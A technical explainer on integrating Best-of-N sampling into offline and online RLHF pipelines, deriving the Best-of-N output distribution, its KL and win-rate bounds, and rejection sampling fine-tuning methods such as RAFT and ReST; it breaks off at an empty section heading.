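# Integrating Best-of-N sampling into offline and online RLHF pipelines

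## Best-of-N sampling and the places it can enter RLHF training

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. It draws N responses to one prompt, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model, using people's judgements of its responses to train it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers first used Best-of-N as an alternative to RLHF training or as a baseline for it. But Best-of-N also separates better responses from worse ones, and RLHF trains on such comparisons, so Best-of-N can also supply the training data or set the training target.

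Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. In RLHF, this distribution is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and generating a response means drawing a sample from it.

### One prompt through the standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the RLHF pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

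The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, and developers train a pretrained model to reproduce those answers. The resulting model can answer the bread question instead of continuing the text. It also becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed so that developers can measure how far later training has moved the model from it.

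The next step is to collect preference labels. The model writes several answers about bread, and a person decides which is better. A preference pair consists of a chosen answer ($y_w$, for "winner") and a rejected one ($y_l$, for "loser"). Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers at a time. This is efficient because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, and labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

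Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Fitting minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. The formula depends only on differences in $r$, so the zero point of $r$ is arbitrary.

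Imagine that the fitted reward model gives these (invented) scores to five answers:

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Yeast makes gas" | 0.4 |
| B | Yeast ferments sugar into carbon dioxide | 1.2 |
| C | The oven's heat stretches the flour | −1.1 |
| D | As B, and adds that gluten traps the gas | 2.0 |
| E | A bread recipe | −0.3 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the 0.8 gap between D and B means a person would choose D over B about 69% of the time, and the 3.1 gap between D and C means they would choose D over C about 96% of the time.

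The last stage, policy optimisation, trains the policy to earn high scores without straying far from the reference policy. Its usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and, in the reward term, over responses drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It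 discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the solution is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of D against C rise by a factor of $e^{3.1}$, about 22; halving $\beta$ makes the factor nearly 500. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every text the model could write, so practitioners train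 a model to approximate $\pi^*$, in one of two main ways.

### Reinforcement learning and DPO

One route is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses and training adjusts their probabilities according to the reward. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. The baseline is typically an average reward, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy.

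Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a value network that predicts the expected reward and serves as the baseline. It also clips the objective so that moving probabilities far from their values at sampling time brings no further gain. PPO needs a lot of memory because it must load the policy, value network, reward model and reference model at once, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*.

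Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The five bread answers have an average reward of 0.44, so before the division D gets +1.56, C gets −1.54, and A gets almost zero.

The other route is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived by running the exact solution backwards. Let $\Delta_\pi(x,y)$ stand for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy $\pi$ makes a response likelier than the reference policy does. Solved for the reward, the exact solution reads

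$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

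$\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and the average is over preference pairs. Each $\Delta$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely a response has become than it was under the reference policy. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both $\Delta$ terms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. The loss depends only on the gap between the two $\Delta$ terms, and it falls as the chosen response's $\Delta$ rises relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order change the parameters most. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling faster.

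### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a dataset fixed before optimisation starts. Online training repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, has a person or a model judge them, and updates the policy on the results. In the PPO stage of the standard pipeline, a frozen reward model judges the responses, so training can be online without new human labels.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and varied only whether the responses came from a fixed dataset or the current policy. On four open datasets, with a "golden" preference model standing in for human judges, online training reached higher peak win rates (the share of comparisons won against a fixed baseline policy) and generally did better at the same KL divergence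 from the starting model. The source of the responses evidently matters in its own right, at least in that controlled setting.

Data sampled from the model being trained can still be offline data. In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues give for DPO, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and people label them before training begins. The responses match the policy at the first update, but less and less closely afterwards. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies the same idea to research agents, which are models that search for information over many steps. The fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and another language model scores them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst produced about 21,000 pairs for DPO. This training was also offline, because the attempts were collected only once.

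Training can also fall between fully offline and fully online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this range with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Training is fully online at $s = 1$. Iterative DPO has a much higher $s$ because it trains in a few large rounds, each using fresh responses from the latest policy. Even GRPO, normally an online method, can train on stale samples. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) presents a variant that makes 4,096 updates from only four rounds of generation. Moving towards the offline end is appealing largely because it costs less. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that offline preference optimisation avoids generating and scoring responses at every update.

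### Best-of-N as a way to answer

In its original form, Best-of-N involves no training. The policy draws N responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. A reward model scores each one, and the system returns

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

For the bread question with N = 5, the user receives response D and does not see the other four. When the next user asks the question, the same unchanged model generates five new responses.

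Stiennon and colleagues described best-of-N sampling in 2020, in an appendix to their work on summarising Reddit posts, as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They tried values of N from 8 to 512. They also used it to collect training data for reward models, before it became a common way to train the policy. They sent some of the selected summaries to labellers and added the resulting comparisons to the training data of later reward models. One batch included 1,426 comparisons between best-of-8 summaries and human-written ones.

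A year later, best-of-N sampling outperformed reinforcement learning in a direct comparison. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest supervised model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a PPO-trained version of the model to the same baseline 58% of the time, although both methods optimized the same reward model's score. Nakano and colleagues suggested that many attempts help when browsing is unpredictable, since the system can visit more sites and judge what it found with hindsight. However, best-of-N sampling used 64 attempts on every question, while the PPO model used one. Avoiding this repeated computation is a good reason to try to train the model to produce similarly good answers in a single attempt.

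The terminology in older papers can be confusing. Nakano and colleagues called their inference-time procedure "rejection sampling". Lambert uses that term for fine-tuning a model on the selected responses, and uses "Best-of-N" only for selection that leaves the model unchanged.

### Four points of entry into training

The simplest way to use Best-of-N sampling in training is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the policy on the winning responses. Developers add the bread question and answer D to a dataset, do the same for thousands of other prompts, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the result. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The losing responses are used only for comparison when choosing the winner, so the policy trains on D and receives no direct signal that C was bad.

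Pairing the winner with a loser recovers some of that information. D becomes the chosen response, C the rejected one, and DPO trains on the pair. The *OffSeeker* rule would produce four pairs from the same five answers by pairing each of D and B with each of C and E. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build preference data is to sample several responses from one model and have a judge pick the better and worse ones. Bai and colleagues used N = 5 and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, rose from 22.5% with ordinary offline DPO to 26.0%. The gain is hard to attribute to selection alone, because the new pairs also replaced the dataset's existing responses with the model's own.

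Best-of-N can also supply one side of each comparison in an online loop. The current policy writes one answer, then draws several more (for example, five) and submits the best of them as the second. A judge compares the two, and the policy updates before the next round. The selected answer tends to be better than a typical draw, which shifts exploration toward better responses. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, this raised the LC win rate of online DPO from 33.17% to 34.12%, a small difference from a single reported comparison. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses a similar scheme in its simulations, with the best of several candidates as the second response, which adds some optimism to the search.

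The remaining option, BoN distillation, trains the policy to match the output distribution of Best-of-N, so that one sample from the trained policy behaves like the best of N samples from the old one. If the five bread answers were the only possible ones and equally likely, and we drew five with repeats allowed and kept the best, D would win about 67% of the time, B 25%, A 7%, and the other two hardly ever. A distilled policy should give each answer roughly that probability in a single draw. Fine-tuning on winners approaches the same distribution one example at a time, whereas distillation methods can use its known mathematical form.

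Distillation aims to make selection unnecessary when the model answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) instead trains a policy that will keep using Best-of-N. Its objective, max@k, is the expected reward of the best of k samples. For the five bread answers, this objective would use D's reward of 2.0, while ordinary reinforcement learning would use the average of 0.44. A policy trained this way can still score well with some poor answers, as long as one of the k is good.

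## What selecting the best of N does to the output distribution

Best-of-N does not change the model's weights, but the selected responses in effect come from a different policy. That policy's probabilities depend on the reference policy's probabilities and on how the reward model ranks the responses. Deriving them shows how much selection improves the responses and how far it moves them from the reference policy. It also shows that the Best-of-N policy is the solution to a KL-regularised RLHF problem with an unusual reward.

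### The distribution of the winner

The reward quantile of a response $y$, written $q(y)$, is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. A response at quantile 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's responses. Suppose for now that a prompt has very many possible responses, each very improbable, and that no two have the same score. The quantile of a response drawn at random from the reference policy is then uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores, because a tenth of the responses fall in each tenth of the ranking.

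Best-of-N draws N of these quantiles and keeps the largest. The largest is below some value $u$ only if all N are, which happens with probability $u^N$. The winner's quantile therefore has density $N u^{N-1}$, where a single draw has density 1. Selection multiplies each response's probability by this factor:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; N\, q(y)^{N-1}$$

With N = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely and a median response about 2,000 times less likely. The multiplier on a response's probability equals 1 at the quantile $N^{-1/(N-1)}$, which is 0.83 for N = 16, so only the top 17% of responses become more likely. No response becomes more than N times as likely, so if the reference policy writes a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will produce it at most 16 times in a million.

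The formula needs a correction when the same response can turn up more than once among the N draws. Let $q_<(y)$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score strictly lower than $y$. For $y$ to win as the $i$-th draw, the $i-1$ draws before it must score strictly lower, and the $N-i$ draws after it must score no higher. Adding up these probabilities over every position $i$ gives the exact form that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived:

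$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; q(y)^{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\frac{q_<(y)}{q(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The theorem assumes a strict order over responses, but the same counting covers different responses with equal scores if the system keeps the one it drew first. The sum lies between 1 and N. It is 1 for the worst response, which can win only if all N draws produce it, and approaches N for good responses that are individually rare. When all scores differ, the whole expression simplifies to $q(y)^N - q_<(y)^N$.

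The correction makes a large difference if the five bread answers are equally likely. Answer D has $q = 1$ and $q_< = 0.8$, so for N = 5 the sum is 3.36 and D's probability is 0.2 × 3.36, the 67% given earlier. The simpler formula gives 0.2 × 5, or 100%, which is wrong because sometimes none of the five draws is D.

### Drift and win rate

When there are no ties, a response's chance of beating a random response from the reference policy is its quantile. The win rate of any policy against the reference policy is therefore the average quantile of its responses. For Best-of-N, this average is

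$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\, du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

We can also show this without calculus. If we draw N + 1 responses from the reference policy and set one aside as the opponent, each response is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent is the best with probability 1/(N + 1).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier $N q^{N-1}$ over the winning responses. The logarithm of the winner's quantile averages $-1/N$, which gives

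$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against the reference policy | Share of responses that gain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.667 | top 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | top 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | top 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | top 6% |

Returns diminish quickly as N grows. The second sample raises the win rate from 50% to almost 67% and adds 0.19 nats of KL divergence. Going from 16 samples to 64 raises the win rate by only about 4 percentage points and adds 1.34 nats. At large N, each doubling roughly halves the small remaining loss rate but adds nearly 0.69 nats.

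These win rates use the reward model's ranking to determine the winner, so human judges who disagree with that ranking will report lower win rates.

### Why both figures are upper bounds

Researchers going back to Stiennon and colleagues had treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula and $N/(N+1)$ are both only upper bounds.

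The proof arranges the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each a block as wide as its probability under the reference policy. Sampling a response is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the response whose block contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and takes the response at the rightmost one. The position of that point has density $N u^{N-1}$, and its KL divergence from a uniform point is exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The output identifies only the block, not the position inside it. Discarding information can never increase a KL divergence, so the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

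The win-rate proof uses the same picture. If a tie counts as half a win, a response's chance of winning is the midpoint of its block. The rightmost of N points tends to fall in the right half of its block, so the midpoint understates its position, and the true win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$.

How much the bounds overstate depends on how often the reference policy repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL gap is at most

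$$2N(N-1)\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^2$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical, so the whole expression is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the N samples. Long, open-ended answers rarely repeat, so the formula is almost exact for them. The corresponding gap in the win rate is at most $(N-1)/2$ times the same sum.

For prompts with only a few plausible responses, the formulas can be badly wrong. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With many samples, Best-of-N almost always returns the good one. Its KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, because the probability of the good output can at most double. The win rate can't exceed 0.75, because the reference policy also produces the good output half the time and ties. At N = 64, the formulas would give 3.17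 nats and 0.985. If the best response has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy, the KL divergence levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the win rate at $1 - \varepsilon/2$.

The same thing happens with real models. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts from the Alpaca dataset on Google's Gemma 9B model, with the response's own log-likelihood as the reward. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. They propose using the winner's probability under the reference policy to estimate the divergence instead. This estimate treats the winner as the top-ranked block on the line and everything below it as continuous. It followed the true value closely in their tests, but it varies a lot from draw to draw when a rare response may or may not turn up.

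Many papers compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. Those that used the formula to calculate Best-of-N's divergence overstated it, so its true curve is at least as good as the published one.

### The RLHF problem that Best-of-N solves

The exact solution of the KL-regularised RLHF objective reweights the reference policy in proportion to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The Best-of-N distribution fits this template once its own multiplier is written as an exponential:

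$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y)^{N-1} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(N-1)\log q(y)}$$

Comparing the two gives a reward of $\log q(y)$ and a penalty weight of $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. As Sessa and colleagues point out, Best-of-N therefore solves a standard RLHF problem in which N sets the strength of the regularisation. The penalty weight is 1 for two samples and 1/63 for 64 samples. If responses can repeat, the reward gains a small correction, equal to $1/(N-1)$ times the logarithm of the sum in the exact formula, which never exceeds $\log N/(N-1)$.

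The log quantile is zero for the best response, −0.69 for the median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile. Halving the quantile always lowers the reward by the same amount, so dropping from the second percentile to the first lowers it as much as dropping from the top to the median. This reward therefore penalizes bad responses severely and adds little for turning a good response into an excellent one. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit than a raw reward score.

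This reward depends only on the ranking of the scores. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged. If the reward model gave answer D a score of 20 instead of 2.0, Best-of-N would behave the same. Under the ordinary RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$, the change would raise D's odds against answer B from about 2:1 to more than 100 million:1.

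Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, not the sizes of the gaps between their scores. This suits reward models trained on preference labels, because the sizes of those gaps are only as reliable as the Bradley-Terry model. But it also means that best-of-N ignores real differences in how much the choice of response matters. It applies the same reweighting whether a prompt's responses are all nearly equally good or some are useful and others dangerous.

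### When it matches ordinary RLHF on the raw reward

Best-of-N and ordinary RLHF produce the same distribution when the log quantile is a linear function of the raw reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only such case for continuous rewards and a matching KL divergence. In this case, the reward has a maximum, and the amounts by which responses fall short of it follow an exponential distribution with mean $\beta(N-1)$. There is no particular reason to expect real reward scores to be distributed this way.

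For scores that roughly follow a bell curve, there is an approximate match. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, derive it under what they call strong assumptions. In the simplest case, with one bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$, Best-of-N resembles ordinary RLHF with the penalty weight

$$\beta \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log N} - \dfrac{\log\log N + \log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log N}}}$$

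With $\sigma = 1$, this weight is about 0.62 at N = 16 and 0.32 at N = 1,024, so drawing 64 times as many samples only halves the effective penalty on the raw reward. The corresponding weight on the log quantile falls from 1/15 to 1/1,023. It falls faster only because the units differ, since the best responses are crowded together at the top of the quantile scale.

Best-of-N can also approximate the RLHF solution when outputs are very long. Balasundaram and Rameshwar model text as a Markov chain, in which each step depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, and assume that the total reward is a sum of local rewards. If N grows exponentially with output length, the KL divergence between the Best-of-N distribution and the RLHF solution, divided by the length, shrinks to zero. Earlier work had shown this for independent tokens. The result is more theoretical than practical because it requires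 so many samples. With an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, an output of 100 tokens would already need about 22,000. A small divergence per token can also add up to a large one over the whole text.

### Close to the best win rate for a given drift

Since Best-of-N optimises the log quantile, one can ask whether some other policy would win more often without drifting any further. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the best possible policy. The win rate is the average quantile, so maximising it at a fixed KL divergence is another RLHF problem, this time with the quantile itself as the reward. Its solution is

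$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c\,q(y)}$$

where the constant $c$ depends on how much drift is allowed. The optimal policy reweights responses by an exponential function of the quantile, and Best-of-N by a power of it. These are different distributions, but they win almost equally often. The gap is largest at N = 2, where the optimal policy would win 67.6% of the time for the same KL divergence and Best-of-N wins 66.7%. At N = 4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%. Gui and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N is "essentially optimal" on this trade-off.

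Beirami and colleagues compare Best-of-N with a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one passes a fixed reward threshold. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, this procedure wins only about 74% of the time, against 80% for best-of-4. If the threshold is set so that it needs four draws on average, it wins 87.5% of the time, but its KL divergence is about twice that of best-of-4. Best-of-N is close to optimal in how much it gains for a given KL divergence, but other methods can gain more per sample.

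One of the theorem's assumptions is that rewards are continuous and distinct, which is reasonable for long responses but poor for short factual ones. Another is that KL divergence can stand in for unwanted changes in the policy's behaviour. Gui and colleagues' own experiments cast some doubt on this, because fine-tuned models with similar estimated KL divergences could differ greatly in response length.

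A more important assumption is that the same reward is used to select responses and to judge which is better. A trained reward model makes mistakes, and selection favours responses it overrates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that even with an imperfect reward model, no method that only samples from the reference policy and queries the reward model can guarantee a win rate more than a logarithmic factor better than that of best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

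The result also doesn't cover average reward, and maximising that can lead to a very different policy. Suppose one response in a thousand to a prompt is worth 1,000 points and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 finds the 1,000-point response about 0.4% of the time. A policy that maximised average reward at the same KL divergence would produce it about 15% of the time. That policy would leave the relative probabilities of the other responses almost unchanged and win only about 58% of comparisons, while best-of-4 would win 80%. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of the reward is meaningful. It might be if the reward measured money or lives saved, but preference labels alone can't establish such a scale.

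Errors in the reward model also do more damage when the goal is average reward rather than win rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which Best-of-N's shortfall in average true reward is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's typical error. Sriraman and Block argue that such cases hardly affect the win rate, because the cases depend on rare responses with very high rewards.

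### Selecting again from a selected policy

Suppose training has produced a policy whose single responses are distributed exactly like the best of N responses from the reference policy. Drawing N responses from the trained policy and keeping the best is then equivalent to drawing N groups of N from the reference policy and keeping the best of all $N^2$ responses. The best response in one group falls below quantile $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the best across N groups falls below it with probability $(u^N)^N = u^{N^2}$.

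$M$ rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^M$. Ten rounds of best-of-2, for example, are equivalent to best-of-1,024, even though each round compares only two responses per prompt. Sessa and colleagues use this rule to justify a training algorithm that repeatedly distils best-of-N with a small N into the policy. The equivalence is exact only if the policy learns each distribution perfectly and the reward model ranks responses the same way in every round.

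The rule also shows that comparing each round only with the one before can be misleading. In repeated best-of-2, every new policy beats its predecessor 66.7% of the time and is only 0.19 nats from it, which suggests steady progress with little drift. Against the original reference policy, however, the win rate rises by less each round, from 66.7% to 80%, 88.9% and 94.1% over the first four rounds. Drift from the reference also grows faster than the individual steps suggest. Ten steps of 0.19 nats add up to 1.9, but the tenth policy is about 5.9 nats from the reference.

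## Fine-tuning on the winning responses

The rule for repeated selection assumes that training can copy the Best-of-N distribution into the policy. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is the simplest way to attempt this. One round has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The easiest option is to reuse the prompts from supervised fine-tuning, although Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting.
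2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every response with a reward model or, if the answers are checkable, with a verifier (a program that marks them right or wrong).
4. Keep the best responses and fine-tune the model on them.

The loss in the last step is the ordinary supervised one, averaged over the set $\mathcal{W}$ of winning responses and their prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{W}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

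### The best per prompt or the best overall

Per-prompt selection keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Overall selection pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the K with the highest scores. Suppose a model writes four responses to each of three prompts, and a reward model gives them these invented scores:

| Prompt | Scores | Kept per prompt | Kept overall (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
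| The bread question | 0.4, 1.2, −1.1, 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| "What is 7 × 8?" | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, −0.5 | 3.1 | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 |
| "Write a poem about rain" | −0.6, 0.3, −1.2, −0.2 | 0.3 | none |

Both rules keep three responses, but overall selection takes all three from the arithmetic prompt. The high scores on that prompt may be meaningless, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A reward model that scored the arithmetic answers 3 points lower would fit the labels equally well. With those scores, per-prompt selection would keep the same three responses, but overall selection would take all three from the bread question.

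*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) mainly used per-prompt selection for this reason. It also added random errors to the rewards, in one case with an offset shared by all responses to a prompt, and training still went well. Selecting the best responses across all prompts makes sense when scores are comparable between prompts, and it can need fewer samples, since one response per prompt is enough.

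A fixed score threshold, like overall selection, can leave harder prompts with no training data. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) noted this problem in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, where they kept every response above a threshold. They also tried setting the threshold for each prompt at a percentile of that prompt's scores, and got similar results.

### What the policy learns from winners

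Per-prompt selection produces samples from the Best-of-N distribution $\pi_N$. Sessa and colleagues show that fine-tuning on these samples minimises a KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\big[\log \pi_N(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $\theta$, and the second is the fine-tuning loss on winners. With enough winners and a flexible enough model, the minimum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi_N$. The divergence being minimized is the forward KL, which averages over responses from the target distribution, whereas the reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses.

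The forward KL is very large if the policy almost never writes a response that Best-of-N sometimes selects. With the bread answers, Best-of-5 usually returns D but sometimes B or A. A policy that always wrote D would earn a higher average reward than Best-of-5, but its forward KL would be infinite because it could never produce B or A. Fine-tuning on winners therefore pushes the policy to produce every response that can win, including mediocre ones that won because the other samples were worse. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that training on the forward KL alone raised the reward quantile less than training on objectives that included the reverse KL.

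The loss ignores the losing responses, so it treats a near miss the same as a terrible answer, and answer C becomes less likely only as the winners take up more of the probability. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with fine-tuning on correct answers alone. DPO scored 4.8% higher with one attempt per question, but 11% lower on finding at least one correct answer in eight attempts. This fits the idea that training on winners preserves variety, though the two methods differ in more than their use of losers.

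When a verifier scores the responses, all correct ones tie. If developers keep one of them at random, it follows the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, whatever N is. Drawing more samples makes a hard prompt more likely to get a correct response, but doesn't make that response any better.

### One round or many

The one-shot version is offline training. A frozen model generates all the responses, and training ends after fine-tuning on the winners. The repeated version samples each round's responses from the newly tuned model, which makes it closer to online training, much like iterative DPO.

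RAFT is an early example of the repeated version. Dong and colleagues started with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and used 2,048 prompts per round. The reward levelled off after 15 to 18 rounds with N = 8, and after 10 to 12 rounds with N = 16 or 32. With a sampling temperature of 0.85, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with N = 8, 2.25 with N = 16 and 2.33 with N = 32, so quadrupling N added only 0.15 to a gain of about 1.4.

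If each round had copied its target perfectly, 15 rounds of best-of-8 would have been equivalent to choosing the best of about 35 trillion samples from the starting model. The trained policies fell far short of this. At temperature 1.0, the starting model's best-of-32 responses had an average reward of 3.43, while single responses from the policy trained with N = 32 averaged 2.29, even after ten or more rounds.

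With a verifier, later rounds can help because the policy copies winning responses imperfectly and because prompts that had no winner may get one. If copying were perfect, the policy would always answer prompts that already had a winner correctly, so more rounds would not help on those prompts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses the repeated version as a baseline on factual questions, with up to 15 rounds and an early stop if validation accuracy doesn't improve for five in a row.

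ReST reuses each batch of samples several times. In a "Grow" step, the current policy generates the responses, and in several "Improve" steps, developers fine-tune it on the responses that pass a rising threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this on machine translation, generating from 25 to 1,000 candidates per sentence depending on the dataset. The German-to-English results, with 100 candidates per sentence, separate the effect of selection from that of extra training:

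| Training | Average reward (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |

Training on the model's own unfiltered translations added only one point, so most of the gain came from selection. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated one Grow step best, even though further steps kept raising the reward.

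Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes repeated rounds of this fine-tuning on a large chat model. Meta trained five RLHF versions, collecting new human preferences and retraining the reward model along the way. Up to the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, and after that it applied PPO on top. The third version was trained only on the second version's samples, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. The report calls the improvement considerable but gives no figures for it.

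### Whose responses, and at what stage

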